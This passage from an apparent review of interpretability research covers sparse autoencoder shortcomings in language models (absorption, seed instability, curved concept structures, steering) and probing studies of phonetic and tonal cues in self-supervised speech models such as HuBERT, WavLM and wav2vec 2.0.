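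One cluster in GPT-2 contains eight latents for the days of the week. Seven of them respond to one day each. The eighth, latent 8838, seems to mark a missing space before the day's name when it is read together with the others, although on its own it looks like a second latent for Tuesday. The evidence comes from *Friday*, for which GPT-2 has different tokens with and without a space in front. The token with a space activates the Friday latent, while the token without one activates the Friday latent and latent 8838 about equally.

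Latent 8838 could still have a single meaning. If it represents the name of a day without a space, and responds most strongly to Tuesday, the first label was wrong. To find out, a researcher could activate it alone and then together with the Friday latent, and compare the effects on the model's output.

In other clusters, the relative activity of the latents varies by degrees with context. A group of latents in Gemma responds to the word *of* in phrases about quantity, with one latent for "some of" and another for "all of". The first is the more active of the two for "many of", and the second is for "almost all of". A similar cluster in GPT-2 responds to *how*. "How did you guys meet?" and "how difficult this issue is" mainly activate different latents, but both latents are active for "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this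 mixture may represent the model's uncertainty. If so, it would resemble a listener's graded response to an ambiguous sound, though the activity alone doesn't show that later layers use it as a signal of uncertainty.

Clarke and colleagues found these cases by looking through clusters, so we can't tell from these cases how common such latents are. Most latents in the clusters still made sense individually. They also compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 49,152 latents and found that co-occurrence fell steadily as the number of latents rose. They concluded that the problem mainly affects small SAEs with coarse latents.

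### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries also have problems. One is splitting, in which several specific latents replace a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one latent in Gemma-2-2B for tokens that start with a lower-case l and another for tokens that start with a capital L. This split may be harmless, since a researcher can easily see what the two latents have in common.

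However, splitting doesn't always reflect a distinction in the data. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data that contained only two features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower sum of error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

Absorption is harder to notice. It can occur when one feature is present only if another is, as with the word *short* and the property of starting with s. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both have a value of 1. An SAE with a separate latent for each would have a sparsity penalty of 2. It could instead use one latent for *short* whose direction combines both features, which would lower the penalty to √2, or about 1.41, with equally good reconstruction. The latent for words starting with s can then stay at zero on *short*, even though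 the model still represents the word's first letter.

Chanin and colleagues found this in an SAE with about 16,000 latents. They gave Gemma prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. Latent 6510 was active on most words that start with s and had an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.) But it was inactive on *short*, where latent 1085, a latent for that word, was active instead.

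The direction of latent 1085 overlapped only slightly with the direction that a probe had found for starting with s. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 was about five times as active on *short* as latent 6510 was on other words, so it contributed about as much in the probe's direction as latent 6510 did on those words. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, and no other latent had a comparable effect. This effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the part of latent 1085 that pointed in the probe's direction.

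This is strong evidence for one word. To estimate how often absorption happens, Chanin and colleagues counted the words whose first letter the probe identified but the matching latents missed, and checked whether a single other latent was mainly responsible for the model's answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Shi and colleagues report average rates of up to about 35 per cent, but these depend on hand-chosen thresholds and a single spelling task.

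Absorption rose with dictionary size, whereas Clarke and colleagues found that co-occurrence fell. The two trends may be linked, because when a specific latent absorbs a general one, the two are no longer active together. Part of the independence in large dictionaries could therefore come from latents that fail to activate when they should.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a model had one correct list of features and SAEs could find it, training an SAE twice should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder directions, which detect the latent, and between their decoder directions,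 which rebuild the activation vector.

In Pythia-160M, a small open model, two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each shared 42 per cent of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 per cent. Some of the unmatched latents had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its nearest match in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short fragments inside longer words.

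The amount of overlap depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries and more after longer training. Shi and colleagues cite a study of two dictionaries with only 3,072 latents each, in which 94 per cent of the latents in one had a close match in the other, though several latents could share the same match.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the stability of each latent by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counting how often a similar latent reappeared in the others. Latents reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs on average, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. The unstable latents were active less often, and their labels more often described fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction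 or on the model's predictions, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed as stable ones.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the space they occupied did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE did about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs often describe the same region with different axes, just as two different pairs of perpendicular lines can describe the same plane. The region is fairly large, though, since by a measure of effective dimension the unstable directions occupied about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, compared with 80 per cent for the stable ones.

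Two SAEs that cover the same space with different latents can preserve the same information even though their labels disagree. But a researcher who studies only one of them can't tell from a latent's label whether another SAE would learn the same latent.

### Curved structures

Quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature or the date, may explain some of these differences. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied activation vectors from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Sentences that differed mainly in the day of the week gave vectors arranged in a ring, while temperatures, colours and years formed other smooth shapes. When the researchers moved the vector gradually from Wednesday's average position to Thursday's, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the arrangement seems to affect what the model does.

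An SAE could represent such a ring with a few latents that serve as coordinates and are active for every day, or with a separate latent for each day. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, and found an intermediate pattern in which many latents each covered part of a shape, with a lot of overlap. When they rebuilt the shapes from a limited number of latents, accuracy kept improving as they added latents, well past the number of dimensions that the shapes occupied.

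For example, most of the SAEs had latents that responded to the last digit of a year and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for the digit 5 would respond to both 1985 and 1995. Its meaning is consistent, but a researcher needs the other latents to identify the year. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of two latents, one labelled as cold weather and the other as extreme heat. Neither label shows that both latents belong to a single temperature scale.

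Comparing the latents' directions did not reliably show which latents belonged together. Statistics on which latents were active on the same tokens worked better. They recovered groups for colours and temperatures, and one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific writing that the researchers had not been looking for.

These results could explain why SAEs trained with different seeds disagree, since there are many ways to divide a ring into overlapping pieces. Shi and colleagues report some support for this, as directions from different dictionaries matched poorly overall but better within individual shapes. However, a ring can also form just because neighbouring months or days occur in the same texts, as in the small networks trained on Wikipedia. The experiment that moved between days is better evidence than the ring itself that the model uses the order.

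### Labels and random networks

Researchers score a latent's label by how well a language model can use it to predict the latent's activity on new text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score shows that the latent captures something the model being studied has learned.

Researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A version of Llama wrote a label for each latent, then judged whether marked words in new examples matched the label. Scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. In another control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word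 appeared, so that the word had no consistent representation, and scores fell almost to chance.

Latents from random networks can score well because a random network still gives the same word similar vectors each time. Many of these latents responded to only one or a few tokens, so a label such as "the word *table*" can predict their activity accurately. In trained models, latents in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

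Shi and colleagues describe an older experiment that shows how easily people find patterns in examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that produced the highest values along different directions in the language model BERT. Annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for the model's own coordinates and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. One coordinate received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on a different collection of text, and someone who saw all three might well have called it polysemantic.

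Trained networks do better than random ones on some tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a network that had learned from records of chess games, then tried to reconstruct the board position from the latents. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.85 for the trained network and 0.01 for a random one. SAEs can therefore recover information that a network has learned, but probes scored 0.98 on the same test. Chess also has the advantage that researchers know the correct description of every position, which they don't have for ordinary text.

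### Separating what context predicts from what is new

Standard SAEs process each token's activation vector separately, although the vector already reflects the preceding words. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that the usual training objective implicitly assumes that latents on different tokens are independent. But in the models tested, the vectors for up to 500 preceding tokens explained as much as 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's vector.

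Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each vector into two parts:

x = x_predictable + x_novel

The method builds the predictable part from a weighted average of earlier tokens' codes, using learned weights that depend on the current token. An SAE then describes the remainder, the novel part. On Gemma-2-2B activation vectors for web text, the two parts together explained 79 per cent of the variance, about the same as the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part followed slow changes in the activation vectors, while the novel part followed fast ones. Ordinary SAEs behaved more like the novel part.

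In 50 stories that a language model had written with clear boundaries between events, the predictable codes for two words were much more alike when the words came from the same event than when they came from different events. The other codes showed little of this difference. The method accounts for some of the smoothness in the predictable codes, because the codes for neighbouring tokens average over many of the same earlier words, but this can't explain why the changes coincided with the event boundaries.

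Lubana and colleagues also compared 50 sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which *man* turns out to be a verb, with unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". Only the predictable codes showed a consistent similarity between subject and verb in both kinds of sentence, which the researchers took as evidence that these codes reflect the correct structure. But Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activation vector for *man* can't depend on *the boat*. Similarity between *the old* and *man* therefore can't show that the model has corrected its first interpretation. Similarity between *boat* and the earlier words would be better evidence, because the vector for *boat* can include the correction.

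The method resembles C-CuRE, McMurray and Jongman's model of fricative perception, which also subtracts what the context predicts. In C-CuRE, the remainder was the useful part because it identified the consonant, but in Lubana and colleagues' tests, the expected part contained most of the information about events and sentence structure. The right part to subtract therefore depends on the research question, and keeping only the novel part of each vector would discard much of the model's information about the context.

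### Steering and self-repair

Researchers can steer a latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activation vector or by fixing its value. Wu and colleagues tried this with SAE latents on the same 500 concepts. Their score, from 0 to 2, combined the presence of the concept with fluency and whether the model still followed instructions. Shi and colleagues report an average of 0.165 for SAE latents, compared with 0.239 for a simpler direction taken from labelled examples and 0.894 for asking for the concept in the prompt. The choice of latent was part of the problem, since SAEs did much better in a later study when researchers used labelled data to choose which latent to steer.

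Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48 per cent of them when the researchers added harmful intent to the questions. Suppressing a single latent associated with refusal restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing it on the original questions could not have raised accuracy, which was already 100 per cent. The effect of steering can therefore depend on context simply because the latent affects the answers in some contexts and not in others.

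The effect of steering can also depend on context when a model represents a concept along a curve. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher steers by adding (0, 1). A day at (1, 0) would move to (1, 1), which is outside the circle and in the direction of another day. A day at (0, 1) would move to (0, 2), which only strengthens it because the direction is unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such effects explain why steering with single latents is often unreliable.

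Labels are also poor guides to the effects of steering. Shi and colleagues describe a preliminary test, published in May 2026, with latents from a relative of the SAE that approximates the computations of a model's layers. A language model had to choose which of several latents with similar activating examples would steer the output in a given way. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.457 when given only the examples and 0.381 when also told which later latents each candidate influenced. The test covered only ten groups of latents, but the result fits the idea that two latents can respond to the same text and have different effects because later layers use them differently.

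In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for effects that depend on two features together. Claflin trained an SAE on OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's errors from its latents and the products of pairs of latents. Changing one unit derived from this second network had a different effect on casual, emotional words (such as *totally*) than on words that were formal, unemotional or both. The interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.027), but Claflin had selected this unit from 7,500 for its sensitivity to the experimental conditions. The word groups were also groups of possible outputs, so the result is only weak evidence that the unit's effect varies with the input.

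Removing a component can lead researchers to underestimate its importance, because later parts of the network sometimes contribute more after the removal. This is called self-repair. Suppose two components each add 2 to the model's score for the correct answer. If removing the first raises the second's contribution from 2 to 3.5, the total falls by only 0.5, and the first component seems almost irrelevant. Self-repair could therefore account for Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents matter little, but not for the large effect of removing the latent for *short*.

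Self-repair resembles cue trading in that one contribution offsets another and the output hardly changes. In a listening experiment, though, the experimenter adjusts both cues, whereas in self-repair the second component responds to the loss of the first. Additive models of cue trading don't predict this response, because in them removing the evidence from one cue leaves the other cue's contribution unchanged.

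### Better dictionaries or different assumptions

Some researchers see these problems as faults in current SAEs, and there has been progress in fixing them. Shi and colleagues report on a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs in which larger dictionaries had more absorption in every design except Matryoshka. That design trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, which encourages general latents to survive alongside specific ones. Because this design builds in a hierarchy, it can't show that the model has one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several training runs and built new SAEs from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed the activation vectors about as well as ordinary SAEs.

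Absorption also gives no reason to doubt that models have discrete features. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it with artificial data made from four features whose directions were perpendicular to one another. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the sparsity penalty caused absorption, even though the data still consisted of discrete features.

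Others think it is wrong to assume that features are separate and one-dimensional. Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should look for whole geometric structures, and Lubana and colleagues make a similar argument about structure over time. The two studies share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

Measurements of what SAEs leave out suggest that larger dictionaries alone won't be enough. Shi and colleagues give a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, in which the unexplained share of the variance is

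0.186 + 2.708*n*^(−0.317)

for a dictionary of *n* latents. Going from about 16,000 latents to about a million would reduce the unexplained share from 31 to 22 per cent, and no dictionary would get below 18.6. The lower limit is an extrapolation and might not apply to a different type of SAE. It also has several possible causes, including activity too widespread for a few latents to describe.

So far, the evidence against the standard assumption that features are one-dimensional is stronger than the evidence against the assumption that they add together. In Bhalla and colleagues' mathematical model, an activation vector is still a sum of a few distinct parts, but each part can be a position on a curve instead of a distance along a line. Day of the week and temperature would then be separate variables with several latents each. Claflin's results are evidence against the sum itself, but products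 of latents accounted for only about 5 per cent of the correction that the second network made to the original SAE. A larger dictionary of straight directions can approximate a curve more closely, but the researcher still has to work out which latents belong to that curve.

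## Studies of speech recognition and speech representation models

Speech networks can process the same recordings that experimenters play to listeners. A researcher can lengthen a vowel or raise its pitch and measure the effect on every activation vector. This lets researchers study acoustic cues and network features in one system.

### How the models learn

Most of this research uses four models. Three of them, wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, learn from recordings without transcripts and share a basic design. A first network turns the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound, called a frame. Then 12 or 24 layers update each frame's vector using the vectors of all the other frames. The vector for a frame in the middle of a vowel can therefore carry information about the consonants on either side, or about the talker.

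During training, the model has to fill in randomly hidden stretches of the recording. wav2vec 2.0 has to pick the correct description of a hidden frame from a set that includes wrong ones. HuBERT has to predict which group a hidden frame belongs to. An algorithm groups similar frames, first by their spectrum and then, for a second model trained from scratch, by the first model's activation vectors. WavLM is trained much like HuBERT but also has to handle noise, and its training data include spontaneous speech as well as audiobooks.

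Researchers can then fine-tune such a pre-trained model by training it further on transcribed speech so that it outputs text. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on transcribed audio from the start, using 680,000 hours from the internet. Nobody curated the transcripts by hand, and some paired text with silence, noise or music. As a result, Whisper sometimes outputs fluent sentences when nobody is speaking.

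Like an infant, a model with only pre-training has no labels for b and p. If its vectors show human-like compensation, sound alone must be enough to learn it. A fine-tuned model could have learned the compensation from spelling.

### Pitch and the talker

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and fitted probes to each of each model's 12 upper layers. Absolute F0, in hertz, was easiest to read from the first of these, where the probes explained about 90 per cent of its variation, compared with about 69 per cent in HuBERT's eighth layer. The identity of the speech sound was easiest to read from the middle and upper layers.

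Another probe classified F0 as above or below the talker's median. It did about equally well in every layer, and slightly better in the middle ones. A layer that subtracted the talker's average F0 would produce this pattern, losing absolute F0 and keeping relative F0. But the probes were small networks that could have done some of the correction themselves, for example by detecting a man's voice and applying a lower threshold. The middle layers also kept much of the information about absolute F0, so they may have added a relative measure without discarding the absolute one.

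### A consonant with two readings

The consonant after the s in *speak* counts as a p in English, but it has a short VOT, like the b in *beak*, so on its own it could be either. Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023) used this ambiguity to test HuBERT in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*. They trained one probe to group consonants by sound, putting *speak* with *beak*, and another to group them by English category, putting *speak* with *peak*. They did the same for t and d, and for k and g.

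The second probe could have succeeded just by detecting the s, so Martin and colleagues added other sounds that follow an s, which both probes had to distinguish from the rest. A probe could still combine evidence of an s with evidence of a p or b, but a listener has to do that too.

Both probes were almost perfect in HuBERT's upper layers. Probes on a copy with random weights scored worse but still above chance, so the size of the vectors accounts for part of the success. When the researchers reduced each vector to a few dimensions, probes on the model trained on speech did better than those on both the random copy and a version trained on other sounds.

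HuBERT's vectors therefore seem to contain both the cue and its interpretation in context. This resembles a stable measurement stored next to a decision about it more than a neuron with two unrelated meanings. But the case may have been easier than intended, because all the recordings came from one speaker, who Martin and colleagues suspected might have pronounced the consonants of *speak* and *beak* less alike than most people do.

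### Adding and subtracting speech sounds

If voicing is a feature with its own direction, that direction should be the same for different pairs of consonants. Subtracting the vector for t from the vector for d should leave the voicing direction, and adding it to the vector for p should give b:

b ≈ p + (d − t)

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents d as (2, 5), t as (2, 1) and p as (6, 1). Subtracting t from d gives (0, 4), and adding that to p gives (6, 5), which should be close to b.

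Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested 236 such analogies in English recordings and 468 in recordings of 95 other languages. They averaged the frames of each speech sound to get its vector. An analogy succeeded if the calculated vector was, on average, closer to real examples of b than other speech sounds were, but less close than real examples of b were to each other. The table compares the three models with a standard description of the spectrum.

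| | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| Spectrum | 19% | 19% |

The models were trained only on English, but 68 per cent of the analogies in the other languages involved at least one sound missing from the English set. WavLM's directions therefore extend well beyond the sounds of its training language.

The test is fairly lenient. Since p and d already resemble b more than most vowels do, a calculated vector can beat the average sound without being very accurate. Choi and colleagues also compared the differences between sounds directly, which is stricter but left fewer analogies to test. The models again did better than the spectrum, but this time their middle layers did best rather than their last.

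The way the researchers cut out each sound also made a large difference. When they cut it from the recording before calculating its spectrum, the spectrum succeeded on 67 per cent of the English analogies and 50 per cent of those in the other languages, where it did better than HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Some of the regularity is therefore in the sound itself, although the spectral vectors were all so similar that successes depended on small margins.

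The models did worse when they received each sound without its surroundings. In WavLM, analogies between vowels also tended to work at lower layers than analogies between consonants. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the cues to a consonant often spread into neighbouring sounds, so the model has to gather them from several frames.

### Turning voicing up and down

Choi and colleagues computed a more general voicing direction by averaging WavLM's vectors for all voiced consonants and subtracting the average for all voiceless ones. They then scaled this direction by a factor between −5 and 5 and added it to the frame vectors of one sound in a recording. A separate network turned the altered vectors back into audio.

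They did this for eight features and 3,000 English recordings. As the multiple increased, the acoustic property they measured for each feature rose or fell as expected. The measure for voicing was the average frequency of the sound's energy, which is lower when the vocal folds vibrate. It fell gradually, with no sudden switch from voiceless to voiced. The results were similar when the researchers applied directions from some languages to others.

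In one edited b, subtracting the voicing direction lengthened voice onset time (VOT), while adding it shortened VOT or, with a large addition, made it negative. The researchers did not measure VOT across the whole set.

Other directions changed several cues at once. For example, adding the nasal direction to a b weakened the burst and introduced a low hum. One direction in the network can thus correspond to several cues in the sound, as one would expect of a feature for the category. However, the network that produced the audio was trained on natural speech, so it may have filled in cues that usually occur together. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effects may depend on this network.

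The direction is also an average over many consonants. When the researchers calculated a feature's direction from a single pair of sounds, its cosine similarity to the averaged direction was only about 0.5. They think this is because the two sounds in a pair often differ in other features too, but the averaged direction may still describe some consonants better than others.

### Neighbouring sounds in a single frame

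Listeners often need the sounds around a cue to interpret it. A frame's vector could supply this context, but only if it encodes which sound each feature belongs to. If the same direction represented voicing in every position, an s followed by a d would look much like a z followed by a t, since each pair contains one voiced sound.

In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, the same group (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) calculated separate directions for each position. To find the direction for "the previous consonant was voiced", they took the middle frame of each sound, averaged the frames that followed a voiced consonant and subtracted the average of those that followed a voiceless one. They did this for eight features and five positions, from two sounds before the current one to two sounds after it.

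In WavLM, directions for different positions were nearly at right angles, and the eight features overlapped in a similar pattern at each position. The directions were shorter for more distant sounds. Analogies about the immediate neighbours also worked in the later layers, but analogies about sounds two places away almost always failed.

The positions follow the speech sounds rather than a fixed interval of time. Frames approaching a voiced consonant first align with the direction for "the next sound is voiced", then with the direction for "the current sound is voiced". On average, the two alignments cross at the boundary that human annotators marked. A later layer could therefore use a single frame to correct a cue for the effect of the neighbouring sound. Testing whether the models do this requires experiments that vary the context.

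### Composition within the available dimensions

Choi and colleagues describe these directions as superposed, meaning that the model adds them together in one vector. The stricter sense of superposition requires more features than dimensions. Eight features at five positions make 40 directions, and the version of WavLM they used has 1,024 dimensions in each layer, so all 40 could be at right angles to one another.

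Chance would also produce near-right angles, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. The more informative result is that the model does not reuse one voicing direction for every position. This is good evidence of composition, in which a vector combines separate parts, but it could occur without superposition.

Some directions within a position do overlap. The nasal and voicing directions point partly the same way, and the directions for high and low vowels are roughly opposite. Nasals are usually voiced and no vowel is both high and low, so directions calculated from ordinary speech will reflect those patterns. A shortage of dimensions isn't needed to explain this overlap either.

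WavLM could still use superposition to represent its full set of features. The same vectors also carry information about talkers, words and background noise, and these studies did not try to count all the features. They show only that the vectors have more than enough dimensions to represent the phonetic features tested so far without superposition.

### Sound sequences and assimilation

Three studies repeated listening experiments on wav2vec 2.0, and the first two found context effects. English words can start with *tr* or *sl* but not with *tl* or *sr*. People who hear a consonant between l and r therefore tend to report r after t and l after s. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, made similar series with two synthetic voices and measured how close each sound's vector was to the clear r and l at the ends:

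similarity to r = 1 − *D*_r / (*D*_r + *D*_l)

Here *D*_r and *D*_l are the distances to r and l, each equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity. A score of 0.5 means the sound is equally close to both. In the fine-tuned model's last layer, the preference changed from l to r at step 4 after t and at step 6 after s.

The model that was only pre-trained showed the same bias, but more weakly, starting around the fourth or fifth layer. A model with random weights and one trained on sounds other than speech showed no clear bias. The model can therefore learn something about which sound sequences English allows from speech without spelling, although de Heer Kloots and Zuidema considered their experiments too limited for a general conclusion.

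*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) studies assimilation, in which one consonant changes to resemble the next. English speakers often say "cleam pan" for *clean pan*, because the lips are already closing for the p. Listeners recover the n more readily in "cleam pan" than in "cleam spoon", where the next sound would not cause an m.

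Fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 also restored the original consonant more often when the next sound could explain the change. It still did so in 40 per cent of the other cases, it seems partly because *cleam* isn't a word. Familiar word pairs explain only some of the results. The model correctly transcribed "mab brother" as *mad brother*, a pair that never occurred in its fine-tuning data, but wrote "greak match" instead of *great match*, which had occurred 43 times.

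When the altered form was also a word, as in "a quick rum picks you up" for *run*, the model usually transcribed the altered word, though the next sound still had a small effect. An earlier sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity had no effect, although it does influence people. Pouw and colleagues suggest that learning to fill in short gaps rarely requires such distant context.

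They also used probes to follow the consonant through the layers. When the model wrote *clean*, the probes found an m in the early and middle layers and an n in the last layers. When it wrote *cleam*, they found an m throughout. The speaker had deliberately pronounced a full m, so the change could not have come from a trace of n in the consonant. The researchers also replaced activations in one sentence with those from another, and the results suggest that the model needs very little phonological context to recover the n.

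### Mandarin tones

Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested compensation for pitch. Mandarin's Tones 3 and 4 both fall, but Tone 3 starts low and Tone 4 starts high. After a tone that ends high, a speaker starts Tone 3 higher than usual, which makes it resemble Tone 4. Listeners compensate by reporting Tone 3 more often after a high ending and Tone 4 more often after a low one. Their answers for isolated syllables fall in between.

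The researchers used recordings of 40 speakers to make about 13,700 series of syllables, each going from Tone 4 to Tone 3 in 14 steps. They presented the syllables alone or after a syllable with Tone 1, 2 or 4. One version of wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 1,000 hours of Mandarin without transcripts, and a second was also fine-tuned on 178 hours with transcripts.

Kirby and colleagues measured similarity with the formula de Heer Kloots and Zuidema used. The purely pre-trained model showed no compensation in any layer. In the fine-tuned model, ambiguous syllables became slightly more like Tone 3 after Tone 1, which ends high. But Tone 2, which also ends high, had an effect more like Tone 4's. The shifts were much smaller than listeners' shifts, and isolated syllables did not fall between those in context.

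Probes trained to distinguish Tone 3 from Tone 4 in ordinary recordings gave different results. Their outputs showed some compensation in both models, and the eighth layer of the fine-tuned model came closest to the human pattern.

The probes did badly on isolated syllables, however. Their classifications did not shift from one tone to the other as expected, and for the fine-tuned model they were mostly Tone 4 regardless of pitch. This may be partly because the training syllables came from whole sentences, so their vectors contained context that isolated syllables lacked. The test syllables also lacked the rise that many speakers add at the end of an isolated Tone 3. People can still identify the tones of these syllables, so the models seem to depend more on context than people do.

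### Why the results differ

Kirby and colleagues suggest that tones are harder to learn than l and r because so many other things affect F0, such as the talker and the intonation of the sentence. They also think that some kinds of compensation may require labels. Both fine-tuning and training a probe supply labels that distinguish the tones, and these were the conditions in which compensation appeared.

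The training task may matter too. A model that has learned that r often follows t can use this pattern directly to fill in a hidden sound. To fill in a hidden stretch of Tone 3, the model must predict the pitch the speaker produced, including the effect of the tone before it. Pre-training therefore encourages the model to learn how context affects pitch but does not obviously encourage it to remove that effect.

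The similarity measure could also miss one kind of compensation, because Kirby and colleagues compared each syllable with the two ends of its own series. Suppose a series starts at 100 hertz for Tone 3 and 200 hertz for Tone 4, with an ambiguous syllable at 150. If the model subtracts 30 hertz from everything after a high tone, the ends move to 70 and 170 and the ambiguous syllable moves to 120. The syllable is still halfway between the ends, so the measure would show no effect. But a probe with a fixed boundary at 150 hertz would classify it as Tone 3, as a listener would.

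Real activation vectors are more complicated than this example, but the same reasoning could explain why probes detected compensation in the pre-trained model and the similarity measure did not. It could also explain why the measure worked for l and r. Knowledge of permissible sequences mainly affects ambiguous sounds, so it changes their position relative to the clear ones. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing syllables from every context with the same fixed examples of the two tones.

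The null result is therefore good evidence that context did not shift ambiguous tones towards one end of the series, but weaker evidence that the model made no correction at all. The positive results are also narrow. The study of assimilation mainly tested a fine-tuned model, and the study of l and r tested knowledge of which sounds can occur together, which is different from correcting a tone's pitch for the tone before it.

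### Neurons that respond to several sounds

Individual neurons in speech models can also look polysemantic. Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, a blog post on the smallest version of Whisper, describes a neuron that had both its highest and its lowest values on m sounds, so its value can't simply measure how strongly the recording suggests an m.

Another neuron responded most strongly to the consonant at the start of *jam* and less strongly to *sh*, *tr*, *s*, *ch* and *dr*. Sadov pointed out that these sounds are somewhat alike, so the weaker responses could just mean weaker evidence for the *jam* consonant, rather than that the neuron is polysemantic. The same neuron's negative values were harder to explain, since they occurred mostly on *s* and sometimes on *r* or *t*. These observations come from looking through examples by hand, so they can't show how common such neurons are.

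Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, searched MelHuBERT, a relative of HuBERT, for neurons that were active for only one class of speech sound, one gender or one of three pitch ranges. They counted a neuron as active on a frame if its value was among the top 1 per cent in the layer.

Some neurons qualified for more than one property, most often for gender and pitch, which Lin and colleagues attributed to the correlation between the two. A neuron that tracked only F0 could qualify for both, so the overlap may come from the researchers' categories. They could check this by testing the neurons on recordings of women with low-pitched voices and men with high-pitched voices.

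The neurons for gender affected the output of a model fine-tuned to identify speakers. Removing the contribution of the "female" neurons raised the error rate by 18.6 percentage points for women and 4.1 for men. Removing the contribution of the "male" neurons raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. But neurons for pitch could produce the same result, since pitch helps identify a speaker.

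### Sparse autoencoders for sound

Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, trained SAEs on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, using 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each dictionary had 6,144 latents, eight times the number of dimensions in the layer, with about 50 active on each frame.

To test stability, they trained SAEs from different random seeds and matched latents that were active on mostly the same inputs. They report that more than half of the latents had a match, but in HuBERT the share was 7 per cent in layer 1, 48 per cent in layer 7, 70 per cent in layer 10 and 51 per cent in layer 12. The studies of language-model SAEs also found partial overlap, but they compared the latents' directions instead of their activity, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

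HuBERT and Whisper shared very few latents, at most 180 in the layers compared. The two models were trained on different data and tasks, and they may represent similar information in different ways. A label for a HuBERT latent is therefore a poor guide to Whisper's latents.

Aparin and colleagues also tried to erase the spoken letter A while keeping the other vowel letters recognisable. They had to remove about 1,150 latents, or 19 per cent of the dictionary, before a classifier could hardly recognise A. It could still recognise the other vowels until they had removed more than 27 per cent. The latents therefore separate A from the other vowels to some extent, but the representation of A is spread across many latents.

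A small number of latents can be enough to detect a property even if erasing it requires removing many more. Aparin and colleagues found that 10 to 150 latents captured most of the information about a speaker's gender or whether a recording was noisy. A classifier needed more latents for accents, and erasing the accent information completely required removing about 2,000. The researchers attribute this partly to the many cues that make up an accent, including individual sounds, rhythm and intonation.

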